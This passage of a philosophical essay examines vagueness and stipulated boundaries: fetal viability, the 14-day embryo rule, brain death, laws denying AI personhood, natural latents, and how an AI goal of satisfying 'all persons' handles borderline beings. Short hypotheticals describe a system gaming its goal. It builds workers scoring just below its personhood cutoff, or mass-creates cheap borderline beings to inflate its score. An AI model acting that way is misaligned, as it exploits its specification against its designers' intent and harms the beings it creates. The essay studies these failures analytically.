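- It moves with technology. Doctors put it at about 28 weeks in 1973 and at 23 or 24 weeks by 2022, so a state could now protect a 26-week fetus but could not have protected an identical one in 1973.
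- It depends on place. A 24-week fetus may be viable in a city with advanced hospitals and stop being viable when the woman travels somewhere remote.
- It has no exact position. Doctors can only estimate a fetus's chance of survival, and nobody has settled whether 10, 25 or 50 per cent is enough.

The last complaint shows that viability was never a bright line. The justices in *Roe* replaced one vague word with another that was easier to use, because doctors can at least estimate survival. The other two complaints are strong if viability is supposed to mark a change in what the fetus is. But in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the dissenting justices, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, described the line as a balance between the woman's liberty and the state's interest in fetal life. On this reading it is less strange that hospitals matter, since where the pregnant woman is affects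 whether anyone else can keep the fetus alive. It still isn't obvious why the balance should tip at that point and not a month earlier.

In 2026 the legal line on abortion varies by US state. Some states ban it at almost every stage, some from about six weeks, and others still use viability. The Dobbs majority had asked how a fetus's constitutional status could depend on the woman's location, yet its legal protection now depends on which state she is in. The majority could answer that legislatures, unlike courts, may draw arbitrary lines, but that explains only who may choose the line, since the fetus is the same on both sides of a state border.

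### Fourteen days

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in a laboratory comes from a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. In the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), its members treated the question of when a person begins as a mixture of fact and moral judgement, and asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. They accepted that no single stage of development stands out as the place to stop, but thought that public anxiety called for a precise limit. They chose 14 days because the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of an individual body, appears at about day 15. BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* gives the further reason that three layers of cells with different functions form at about this stage.

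Parliament put the 14-day limit into law in 1990. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), nobody may grow an embryo after the primitive streak appears, or for more than 14 days after the process of creating it began. Counting from the start of the process avoids any dispute about when an embryo first exists during fertilisation, which takes about a day. It may be unclear for a few hours whether a streak has appeared, but the 14-day limit applies either way.

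Even an exact line can be misunderstood. A writer in The Spectator (1984) asked why, if the state declares that "I become Me after two weeks", it lets people destroy "Me" for another 26 weeks. The committee had not declared this. The article also listed other proposed limits, including 18 days from a medical college and 30 to 40 days from an embryologist, and concluded that the limit was all a matter of opinion. That is partly right, but the committee had never claimed to have discovered the limit.

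For decades the 14-day limit did not restrict researchers, because embryos survived in the laboratory for at most five or six days, according to BioNews' *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos*. Once scientists could keep embryos alive for 13 days, some asked for a longer limit so they could study miscarriage and infertility. The regulator now supports doubling the limit, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The law had not changed by November 2025, when the Nuffield Council was still conducting a wider inquiry.

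Because the limit is stipulated, new benefits can be a good reason to extend it, and doing so would not mean admitting a mistake about when embryos begin to matter. But the committee wanted the limit to reassure the public, and it will not do that if lawmakers move it as soon as it begins to prevent something.

Researchers can also build structures that resemble embryos out of stem cells, without fertilisation. A day limit is of little use for these models because some skip early stages and so have no natural day one. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, set no day limit when it revised them in 2025. It asked for oversight of all such models and ruled out placing them in a uterus or growing them to the point of potential viability, which is a vague term.

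### Death

Ventilators created a similar problem at the end of life. The heart of a patient on a ventilator can keep beating for days or longer after the brain has stopped working, and dying is a gradual process in which no single cell's death is decisive. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most American states use as the basis for their own, counts someone as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. It leaves the tests to accepted medical standards.

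The tests do not quite match the definition, which taken literally requires all functions of the brain to have stopped. Doctors check for coma, missing reflexes and an inability to breathe, but in some patients who meet these criteria the brain still regulates certain hormones. British doctors instead define death as the permanent loss of the capacities for consciousness and for breathing, which a patient can lose while the brain still regulates hormones. A committee of the American commission that drafted the model law tried to revise it, but suspended the work in 2023 because its members could not agree. The 1981 wording is still the usual basis of American law.

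The case of Jahi McMath, a thirteen-year-old girl, shows that legal status can change when the facts about a body do not. Doctors in California declared her dead by brain criteria in December 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law does not allow doctors to declare death by these criteria if doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. She remained on a ventilator there until 2018, when New Jersey recorded her death again. The move changed her legal status, but nobody thinks it changed whether she was alive.

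### Laws that deny personhood to AI systems

Some American states have excluded machines from legal personhood before there was any clear need to. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded much the same things from its legal definition of "person" in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI systems, bodies of water, plants, non-human animals and other listed things.

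These laws sort beings by kind, so a court need not ask whether a machine has enough of some capacity to be a person. This makes the rule easy to apply and stops a company from escaping blame by arguing that its software is a separate legal person. But it also means that no evidence about a system could ever count towards its being a person. The category's boundary is also less exact than it looks. A computer that uses living human nerve cells, for example, might be hard to classify.

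Denying an AI system legal personhood implies nothing about what the system is. Corporations have legal personhood though nobody thinks they can suffer, so a legislature could also withhold it from something that can. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would both deny AI systems legal personhood and declare them non-sentient. Legislators can make courts treat every AI system as if it felt nothing, but the declaration would be false if any system did feel something.

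### Why choose a line at all?

The best argument for a stipulated line is that without one, cases are decided separately, and identical cases may be decided in opposite ways. A published limit does for everyone it governs what Williams's scoreboard does for a single agent. People can also plan around it. *Casey* says that liberty could disappear "for want of a line that is clear", since a woman who cannot tell whether she has a right may be afraid to use it.

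A line also leaves less room for abuse. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, asks why people prefer tossing a coin to letting someone pick arbitrarily between two equal claims. He suggests that everybody can see that the coin is unbiased, whereas a person who chooses may favour herself, or overcompensate and favour others, perhaps without noticing. Similarly, a limit fixed in advance prevents managers who would save money by deleting a borderline system from deciding for themselves which side of the line it is on.

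The usual objection is that a bright line treats neighbouring cases differently for no moral reason. An embryo at 13 days and 23 hours is almost the same as one at 14 days and an hour, yet growing the second is a crime. Defenders can reply that the different treatment is justified by the need for a rule rather than by any difference between the embryos, and that any other exact limit would have the same fault. Rejecting all limits on this ground would be close to the line-drawing fallacy.

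This reply is convincing for voting, because someone who misses an election by a day can vote in the next one. It is weaker when the being on the wrong side of the line dies. The defender must then show that either treatment is tolerable throughout the unclear range. If only one treatment is clearly tolerable, say because killing is so much worse than delay, that is a reason to set the limit near the early edge of the range, as Prijić-Samaržija proposed for embryos. But an early limit burdens pregnant women, and no one bears a comparable burden when a laboratory stops growing an embryo on day 14.

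### Can agreement change what is right?

Dougherty argues that an agreement can sometimes remove moral indeterminacy as well as help people coordinate. His example is a noisy party. Music at 8 pm is clearly permissible, music at 3 am clearly isn't, and 11.30 pm is a borderline case. If the residents all agree that parties may go on until midnight and no later, they use two powers that people ordinarily have. They give up their claims to quiet before midnight, which makes music at 11.30 determinately permissible, and they promise to stop at midnight, which makes later music determinately wrong.

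Neighbours can settle on a midnight cutoff for parties without holding a meeting. Jones might stop her party at midnight, Smith might copy her, and after a while everybody does the same. If the neighbours merely put up with this and half resent it, Dougherty thinks nothing has changed morally. If they come to accept it as how things are done there, and everybody knows that they do, they have given up their claims just as they would have by voting. A minority who object keep their claims, unless they accept that the majority may decide. And when an oppressed group has learned to accept its own subordination, its acceptance typically doesn't release others from their duties to it.

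This works because the people who agree are the ones whose claims made the case unclear. A borderline fetus has made no agreement, and nobody else can waive any claim it may have by giving up her own. Dougherty concludes that a community can remove this indeterminacy only by becoming stricter. Its members could bind themselves never to end a pregnancy after a certain week, which would make doing so determinately wrong for them. They cannot make ending a pregnancy before that week determinately permissible. They can only promise not to punish the woman or her doctor, which gives those two legal but not moral freedom. He does not recommend the stricter agreement, because he thinks women's freedom to choose matters more than removing the indeterminacy, and he adds that the range of unclear cases may be small.

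If scientists have accepted the 14-day rule, a scientist who grows an embryo to day 16 breaks an obligation to her colleagues and the public, whatever the embryo's status. But if an embryo at day 10 were a borderline case, their agreement could not make experiments on it determinately permissible. Animals, like embryos, cannot agree to such a rule. A conversational AI system could at least say that it agrees to its own deletion, but whether its words waive anything depends on whether it has any claims to waive, which is in doubt. If its developers had trained it to agree, its consent would also resemble that of the oppressed group.

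### Does the right theory of vagueness matter to the law?

In *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* (2019), Silk argues that the choice between theories of vagueness matters less to law than legal philosophers often think. In one of his cases, a judge must decide whether an ordinance banning vehicles from a park applies to skateboards. Scott Soames had argued that epistemicists, who hold that vague words have exact but unknown boundaries, cannot explain why lawmakers find such words useful. On their view, he argued, a judge faithful to the law should guess which side of the boundary skateboards fall on, whether the ban was meant to reduce pollution or to prevent crowding. Silk replies that, for an epistemicist, a word's boundary depends on how people use it, and the lawmakers' purpose may be part of that use. Evidence about the purpose would then be evidence about the boundary, and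 the judge could properly rule differently for the two purposes.

He also separates what a word means from what a judge may do. An epistemicist can believe that there is an exact, unknowable fact about skateboards and still think the law permits a judge to rule either way. Someone who thinks ordinary speech leaves the boundary open can hold that judges must proceed as if the lawmakers had fixed it. The choice of theory doesn't affect public trust in the courts either, since a ruling on a borderline case looks equally arbitrary whether the line is hidden or doesn't exist.

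Silk's account of what a ruling changes also applies to persons. If we used "leg" to mean tail, the sentence "horses have one leg" would become true, but horses would still have four legs. On one view he describes, a judge who rules that skateboards are vehicles likewise changes the meaning of "vehicle" and not the skateboards. Defenders of the verbal view of vagueness say the same of a parliament that redefines "person". A promise is different because saying "I promise" does create an obligation, which is why Dougherty's neighbours can change what is right, while a new definition by itself cannot.

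The theories differ on what a lawmaker risks by permitting abortion until some week inside the unclear range. An epistemicist must allow that the unknown boundary may fall before that week, which gives her a reason to choose an earlier one. A supervaluationist could vote for the same statute, but her reason would have to come from a further moral principle, such as the extended principle of moral safety.

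## Does a goal stated in terms of "persons" have definite content?

Lawmakers can replace a vague word with an exact limit, but people who build AI systems may leave such words in place. Suppose a company gives a system the goal "satisfy the preferences of all persons". This value target, or description of what the system should pursue, contains at least two vague words, "person" and "preference". It has some definite content, but it does not settle everything the system will have to decide.

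### What the goal settles

If the system runs a city's electricity grid and has to schedule a power cut, it must count the preferences of ordinary adults, who are persons on every sharpening, and can ignore stones, which are persons on none. If every adult would prefer the cut at night, and no borderline being minds, a night cut serves the goal better however we make "person" exact. Most everyday decisions are probably like this.

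The goal also has definite content about how unclear cases relate. If development is what makes someone a person, a system that counts a fetus at week 22 as a person must also count one at week 27. The vague terms "person" and "can hold preferences" are linked too. If each has ten sharpenings, one starting at each week from 20 to 29, there are 100 ways to pair them. But if only a being that can hold preferences is a person, the ability must start no later than personhood, which leaves 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 pairs. A supervaluationist can therefore rule out 45 readings of the goal without deciding whether any particular fetus is a person.

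The goal still leaves open whether the system should count the fetus at week 22, or a program that is a person on three sharpenings out of ten. It may also leave open how many preference-holders there are, as with 50,000 conversations on one language model. And it includes no rule for weighing conflicting preferences.

### Where a classifier draws the line

An engineer would probably train a classifier, a program that learns to sort things from examples people have labelled, rather than define "person" in words. Suppose the examples describe fetuses up to week 15, labelled "not a person", and fetuses from week 35 onwards and children, labelled "person". She leaves out the weeks in between because her labellers couldn't agree. The classifier gives each description a score and answers "person" when the score is above a cutoff. It also scores a fetus at week 24, so it has a boundary even though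 nobody chose one.

A second engineer uses the same examples but starts the training from different random numbers. Her classifier might switch to "person" at week 28, and the first engineer's at week 21. The two programs would give the same answer on every training example but opposite answers for the weeks in between.

A supervaluationist would say that neither program is mistaken, because each has in effect adopted one sharpening of "person". An epistemicist would say that at least one of them is wrong about some fetuses, although no further test could show which. A degree theorist would rather use the score than the cutoff, but the two programs may give different scores at week 24.

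A classifier can draw a boundary that is not a sharpening. A program might count a fetus at week 22 as a person and one at week 27 as a non-person, but any sharpening that counts the first as a person must also count the second. The engineer can test for this error without knowing where the boundary should be. A program can also fit all the examples by learning the wrong feature. If everything labelled "person" had a well-formed human face, the program might count a realistic doll as a person. That is a mistake about a clear case, and adding dolls to the examples as non-persons should correct it. But no number of clear cases will settle whether the boundary belongs at week 21 or week 28.

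The engineer could let the program answer "unclear" for a range of scores. This gives it two cutoffs instead of one, and both would probably move a little if she trained it again. The "unclear" answer is still useful, because the system can treat those beings by a rule people have chosen rather than by an accident of training.

Such accidents matter most if the system can affect which beings exist. A system that needs workers could build them to score just below its cutoff, so that their preferences would not count. It could also make its goal easier to reach by creating huge numbers of beings that score just above the cutoff and want only things easy to provide. The people who wrote the goal are unlikely to have intended either result.

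### Does the world pick out a boundary?

The meaning of "person" may depend on more than the examples people label. According to reference magnetism, which came up in Schoenfield's argument, a word tends to refer to a natural property that closely fits how people use it. The usual source is Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), which responds to a puzzle from Hilary Putnam. Putnam pointed out that if an interpretation of our language only has to make our best theory of the world true, countless interpretations will do, as long as the theory is consistent and the world is not too small. Lewis thought it obvious that our words have fairly definite meanings, so he concluded that there must be another constraint, one we did not stipulate. He proposed that some things and properties are more eligible than others for words to refer to.

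One of Lewis's examples is the invented word "grue". Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Our past use of a colour word might fit grueness as well as it fits an ordinary colour, but grueness is a worse candidate for the word's meaning because it is less natural. Lewis also compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is easy to refer to because the density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly where he ends, which doesn't happen at the edge of the chunk.

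This gives us a reason to reject some strange classifiers. A program that counted beings as persons only if somebody had described them before 2027 could fit every training example, but the property it tracked would be like grueness. It is harder to see how naturalness could give us a reason to draw the line at one week of development rather than the next. Lewis held that naturalness comes in degrees and must be balanced against other things, such as how well a candidate fits what speakers believe. Having developed as far as a typical 23-week fetus seems about as natural as having developed as far as a typical 24-week one, and both fit our beliefs about equally well. Even Bruce has no exact boundary, since he may be shedding hair, like Tibbles.

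Naturalness could even favour a boundary that most people reject. Fertilisation is a more abrupt change than anything that happens in week 23, so if naturalness had enough weight, "person" might apply from conception. Larmer would agree with that result, but this would be an odd argument for it, because the abruptness of a biological change is no reason to think that the change matters morally.

Lewis may not have believed in reference magnetism. He went on to say that one might well call Putnam's problem misconceived, because Putnam seemed to treat language as a store of theory rather than a social practice. Schwarz (2013), in *Against Magnetism*, finds no evidence that Lewis held the view and thinks Lewis's own theory of language counts against it.

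### Concepts that different minds share

Some AI researchers have a related hope, which they call natural abstraction, that different minds learning about the same world will tend to arrive at the same concepts. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes how researchers might use this, by finding out which concepts an AI system already uses and then directing the system towards "user values" expressed in those concepts. In a discussion of *The AI Control Problem in a Wider Intellectual Context*, one participant suspected a connection with reference magnetism but thought that working it out might take a while.

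Children's learning is some evidence for the hope. A toddler who hears "cow" once or twice can often point to another cow. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine that a child's visual input is a million bits long, which gives 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort all possible inputs into cows and other things. The child could not find the right one from a few examples unless nearly all the others were ruled out beforehand. A reader replied that there could still be very many possible meanings if children and adults begin with similar expectations. If so, an AI system with different expectations might learn a different concept from the same examples.

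The evidence about AI systems is mixed. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) reports that most studies find some convergence between models trained for similar tasks, but that its extent is unclear. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the idea that concepts are simply "out there" with fixed boundaries, because their boundaries have repeatedly changed as inquiry went on.

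Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions under which two minds must share a concept. A latent is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain observations. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas. Let Λ be the temperature, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two portions of the gas that are well apart. The first condition is mediation. Once we know the temperature, the state of one portion gives us no further information about the other:

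P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other condition is redundancy, which means that either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature, up to a small error ε:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after we examine that portion. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. A latent that meets both conditions is natural.

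Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also meets the redundancy condition. With no errors, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. By mediation, Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common.
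2. By redundancy, we can work out Alice's latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, so it is something they have in common.
3. So we can work out Alice's latent from Bob's.
4. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent is a function of both only if it meets the redundancy condition.

If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other. So if "person" were a natural latent for both of them, Alice and Bob would have corresponding concepts of a person even if they had never spoken.

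The conditions also work approximately. In the 2024 work, one of the two researchers ran a clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements each of about 150 iris flowers. The labels from each run carried about 1.57 bits of information. Knowing one run's labels left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so the two runs agreed fairly well.

Personhood is a harder case because the two runs used the same four measurements, while two minds might describe beings by different features. "Self-aware" is also vague, so we would need to ask whether Alice and Bob share that concept. The 2024 post also gave no way to bound the error when two agents make slightly different predictions, as people and AI systems surely do.

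### Ten features

Nobody seems to have published an application of natural latents to vagueness, so the following example is only an illustration. Suppose that half of all beings are persons, and that each of ten features, such as memory and language, is present with probability 0.75 in persons and 0.25 in non-persons. Suppose also that the features are independent within each group, so the mediation condition holds exactly.

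Each feature a being has multiplies the odds that it is a person by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each feature it lacks divides them by 3. If we check *n* features and find *k* of them, the odds are 3²ᵏ⁻ⁿ to 1. A being with seven of the ten features has odds of 3⁴ = 81 to 1, which is a probability of 81/82, or 98.8 per cent. If we ignore one of the seven, the being has six of nine features, and the odds fall to 27 to 1.

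| Features present | Using all ten | Ignoring one that is present | Ignoring one that is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Five | 50% | 25% | 75% |

A being with seven features is almost certainly a person whichever feature we overlook, but for a being with five, the answer depends entirely on which one we overlook. Two systems that missed different features could each be 75 per cent confident in opposite answers. Redundancy therefore fails in borderline cases, where we most need the two systems to agree.

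The formula for redundancy doesn't show this, because it averages over all beings. Checking only nine features leaves an average uncertainty of 0.19 bits, hardly more than the 0.16 bits that remain after checking all ten. The average is low because borderline beings are rare in this example. Beings with four, five or six features are 22 per cent of the total but account for 82 per cent of the uncertainty that remains after checking all ten features.

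An example in *Natural Latents* works the same way. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. The two results nearly always match, and the average uncertainty about one result, given the flips that produced the other, is 0.058 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is close to one half.

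The 2025 version of the condition is stricter than a test that leaves out one feature. It would divide the ten features into two groups of five, and each group alone would have to be enough to tell whether the being is a person. The error is then 0.39 bits. By Wentworth and Lorell's result, Bob's latent could leave up to twice that, or 0.77 bits, of uncertainty about Alice's. The greatest possible uncertainty here is one bit, so this guarantee is weak.

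With 100 features of the same kind, in two groups of fifty, the error falls below a thousandth of a bit, so "person" would be an almost perfectly natural latent. But a being with exactly 50 of the features has a 50 per cent probability of being a person, and ignoring one feature still changes that to 25 or 75 per cent. More features only make such beings rarer, at about one in 22 million.

### What the clusters leave open

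The example suggests that a natural latent can determine what the two clusters are like without settling the cases between them. The probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 describe the clusters exactly, but a system that knew them still could not classify the being with five features. In the comments on *Classification of AI alignment research*, one participant argued that there is a natural, precise notion of "human values", much as there is of a flower. Another replied by asking whether an acorn, a fallen dead tree or a log without its bark is a tree, and concluded that we need a theory that works without a precise notion of human values. The first participant could be right even without an answer to these questions.

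A system might take the 50 per cent to mean that it needs more information. That would be correct in the model, where every being belongs to one of the two groups from the start. Day-old chicks are like this, because a chick with ambiguous feathers is already male or female and will eventually show which. Kidd's Orange Red, an apple that James Hutton Kidd bred from two varieties, is different. Kidd knew that it was a cross, so anyone who gave it a 50 per cent chance of being a Red Delicious would have misunderstood what it was. A program that engineers deliberately built with five of the ten features is more like the apple.

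Charles Sanders Peirce described this difference in a 1902 dictionary entry quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He called some questions intrinsically uncertain, meaning that they are uncertain because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because anybody is ignorant. An epistemicist could still accept the 50 per cent, but she would be guessing where the word's hidden boundary lies, not which group the program came from. If the system treats the case like a chick and looks for an eleventh feature, it will get 75 or 25 per cent, but it might have got the opposite answer from a different feature.

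Building many such programs would also make the model inaccurate. In the example, about 6 per cent of beings have exactly five features. If engineers built enough five-feature programs to make up half of all beings, two groups with independent features would no longer describe the population, and a clustering program might well find three clusters. Wentworth and Lorell point out that not every distribution of observations has a natural latent. A system that could build new beings might therefore destroy the pattern that gave its concept of a person a stable meaning.

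In a looser version of the theory, described in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, Alice's latent only has to be a function of Bob's plus some independent random noise. They could then share the concept of a person and still disagree, by chance, about a being with five features. The online post of *Natural Latents* announced a proof that whenever a latent of this looser kind exists, one without the noise also exists. A later update reports a fatal flaw in the proof, so the question is still open.

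Even a perfectly natural cluster might be the wrong one. Among beings alive today, the most natural cluster that contains all the clear persons is probably "human". A hair, a footprint or a few minutes of conversation is usually enough to identify a human, so the redundancy condition holds very well. But a system that used this cluster to decide whose preferences to satisfy would ignore the preferences of an AI system with Rawls's two moral powers, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would count as a person.

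Better predictions would not correct this mistake. Larmer and Tooley could make the same predictions about every zygote and still disagree about whether a zygote is a person. If Larmer's concept were a natural latent, Tooley could express it in his own terms and still deny that all the beings it covers have full moral standing. If "person" gets its reference from its role in moral reasoning, as Sud thinks "wrong" does, a system could not learn what the word refers to just by sorting its observations into clusters.

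## Whose preferences count when membership is indeterminate?

A system that must satisfy "the preferences of all persons" has to identify the persons and, because they disagree, combine their preferences. The result can depend on whether a few borderline beings count as persons. Political philosophers discuss an older version of this problem, the question of who belongs to an electorate.

### Who may vote on who may vote?

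An electorate can't decide by voting who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote on that question. Arrhenius finds it surprising that so little was written about this problem before the work of Robert Dahl and a paper by Frederick Whelan in the 1980s. One popular answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, pointed out that we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know what the voters will decide, which depends on who votes. He concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everybody.

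Dogs and perhaps late fetuses have interests, but Saunders (2012) objects in *Defining the demos* that interests are not enough for a vote, because democracy is about people acting together and so only agents can take part. This excludes dogs, but children become agents gradually, so it is still vague who belongs to the electorate. The objection is weaker for an AI system that serves preferences, because nobody has to cast a ballot. The system could observe the preferences of an infant or a dog and count them.

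In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) says that anyone who designs an AI to follow the combined values of a society must decide whose values to include (he calls this standing), how to find out what those values are, and how to combine them. If a self-driving car learns its driving style from its passengers, only they have standing. They may like to go fast, while everyone else has to put up with the pollution.

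Baum argues that designers can't leave it to the AI to decide who has standing, because any procedure for deciding already includes some beings and excludes others. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Designers may also decide who counts without noticing. According to Kevin Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, methods for aligning AI with human values often combine different people's values only implicitly.

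### Whose volition?

The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. Fred's "volition" is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and should act where those wishes agree.

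The proposal needs a base, meaning the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky chose the billions of humans alive when the AI starts, and left it to them to decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that he edited, defends the choice against including all mammals:

- Including them might be a mistake, and it would be hard to undo.
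- Their extrapolated wishes might be alarming. Animals could outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule over other suffering animals.
- People who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them, and others may think it unfair to give animals votes from the start.

The page acknowledges that the first two reasons would equally allow the builders to extrapolate nobody but themselves. It relies on the third, and adds that animals are not helping with the project and cannot object to it. Infants can't object either, but Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless people who are alive seems unkind, because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, because their relatives might take offence, and because "everyone alive" is a simple boundary.

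Most of these reasons also apply to a fetus at 24 weeks, since it will probably be living in that future a few months later. The encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the base as an open choice and asks whether it should include embryos, fetuses, people with severe dementia and patients in a vegetative state. With about 130 million births a year, roughly 25 million fetuses are between 20 and 30 weeks old at any moment.

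A commenter on the Arbital page lists rival criteria for whose preferences count. Alice wants to give equal weight to every living person, and Bob to every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to depend on present influence. Dennis wants to include all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include future generations. They disagree about the criterion, as Larmer and Tooley do. But if we chose Alice's criterion, we would still have to decide whether a 24-week fetus is a living person, and if we chose Bob's, we would still have to decide what counts as "plausibly".

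Deciding that a being's preferences count also doesn't settle what those preferences are. Yudkowsky worries that an AI extrapolating an infant's wishes in isolation might turn the infant into something other than an adult human, because a six-month-old has no wish to grow up. He raises the same issue about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease.

### A vote with five borderline members

Suppose the system running a city's electricity grid must choose between two schedules for power cuts, A and B. Of 100 clear persons, 51 prefer A and 49 prefer B. Five AI programs also depend on the grid, and all five prefer B. They are borderline persons, and they differ in how developed their capacities are, so on any sharpening where one of them is a person, the more developed ones are persons too. That leaves six sharpenings, on which the number of programs that are persons ranges from zero to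 five.

| Programs admitted | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 49 | A wins |
| 1 | 51 | 50 | A wins |
| 2 | 51 | 51 | Tie |
| 3 | 51 | 52 | B wins |
| 4 | 51 | 53 | B wins |
| 5 | 51 | 54 | B wins |

An epistemicist would say that one row is correct and nobody can know which. A supervaluationist would say that it is determinately true that either A wins, B wins or they tie, but that none of the three results is determinate.

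The order of development limits the possible electorates to six. If we could admit any selection of the five programs, there would be 32. If the programs had disagreed, someone who wanted A to win could then have admitted only those that preferred it.

We could also give each program a fraction of a vote, equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is a person. The most developed one gets 5/6 of a vote, and the others get 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Together they add 2.5 votes, and B wins by 51.5 to 51, although it wins on only three of the six sharpenings. This result depends on giving all six sharpenings equal weight. If we gave the first three rows twice the weight of the others, the programs would have two votes between them, and the result would be a tie.

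The problem disappears when the lead among the clear persons is larger than the number of borderline members. If 53 clear persons preferred A and 47 preferred B, A would win by 53 to 52 even if all five programs preferred B. So the problem might seem rare, as long as borderline members are few and nobody can make more of them.

### Three ways to count

Fractions of a vote are one way of counting borderline cases. Robert Williams compares three, using the bird that likes blue things. The bird values an outcome by the number of blue objects in it. It can peck to the right and create one clearly blue object, peck to the left and create two that are borderline blue, or do nothing. Here are three rules it might follow:

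1. Count the blue things.
2. Count the things of which it is true that they are blue.
3. Add up the degrees to which things are blue.

If every claim is either true or false, the three rules always give the same number, because "it is true that this is blue" then adds nothing to "this is blue" and the only degrees of truth are 1 and 0.

Suppose we give up ordinary logic or the ordinary view of truth. Under the first rule, pecking left adds 2 if the borderline objects are blue and nothing if they aren't, so it is indeterminate whether the bird should peck left or right.

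The second rule gives a definite answer, but it depends on the theory of vagueness. Gap theorists hold that "is blue" is true of neither new object, so pecking left adds 0 and the bird should peck right. Glut theorists hold that "is blue" is both true and false of each object, so pecking left adds 2 and the bird should peck left.

Under the third rule, two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2 and are better than one clearly blue object, while two that are each blue to degree 0.4 add 0.8 and are worse.

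The first two rules can differ because gap theorists have to deny that "it is true that this is blue" and "this is blue" are interchangeable. They say that it isn't true that a borderline object is blue and isn't true that it is not blue. If the two sentences were interchangeable, the object would be both not blue and not not blue, which is a contradiction. On epistemicism, and on the version of supervaluationism that Williams prefers, the sentences are interchangeable, so the second rule is as indeterminate as the first.

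For a system that serves preferences, the rules become:

1. Count the persons whose preferences an outcome satisfies.
2. Count the beings whose preferences it satisfies and of whom it is true that they are persons.
3. Add up the degrees to which the beings whose preferences it satisfies are persons.

In the vote about power cuts, the first rule gives no determinate winner. Under the second rule, A wins 51 to 49 on a gap theory, and B wins 54 to 51 on a glut theory. Under the third rule, B wins 51.5 to 51 if the degrees match the fractions above.

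A programmer could choose between these without realising it. Suppose her program keeps a record for each being, with a field called "person" that must be true or false, and counts the beings whose field is true. She may think she has only written down the first rule. But if the field is false until somebody confirms that the being is a person, the program will leave out borderline beings, as a gap theorist would. If the field is true until somebody shows that the being is not a person, the program will count them, as a glut theorist would.

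Williams observes that under the second and third rules, what we ought to do can be determinate even when what we value is vague. He doesn't claim that this is a reason to adopt them, and he notes that the rules may have borderline cases of their own, since it can be vague whether it is true that something is blue.

### When the agent can create members

The bird's choice was about creating things, and an AI system could face the same choice about persons. Suppose it has 100 units of some resource. Creating and satisfying a definite person takes 10 units, while creating and satisfying a being that is a person to degree 0.4 takes 1 unit. The system can make 10 definite persons or 100 of the borderline beings.

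| Rule | Ten definite persons | 100 borderline beings |
|---|---|---|
| Count the persons | 10 | 0 or 100, indeterminate |
| Count those of whom it is true (gap theory) | 10 | 0 |
| Count those of whom it is true (glut theory) | 10 | 100 |
| Add up the degrees | 10 | 40 |

The rules differed on one close result in the vote, but here they differ on what kind of beings the system should fill the world with. The system will also look for whatever scores best, so a flaw in the rule matters more than it would for an agent that merely comes across borderline beings. Under the third rule, definite persons give 0.1 points per unit used, so a being that is a person only to degree 0.01 would score better per unit if it needed less than a tenth of a unit. Parfit found a similar problem for theories that add up welfare, since a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can have a higher total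 than a smaller, flourishing one.

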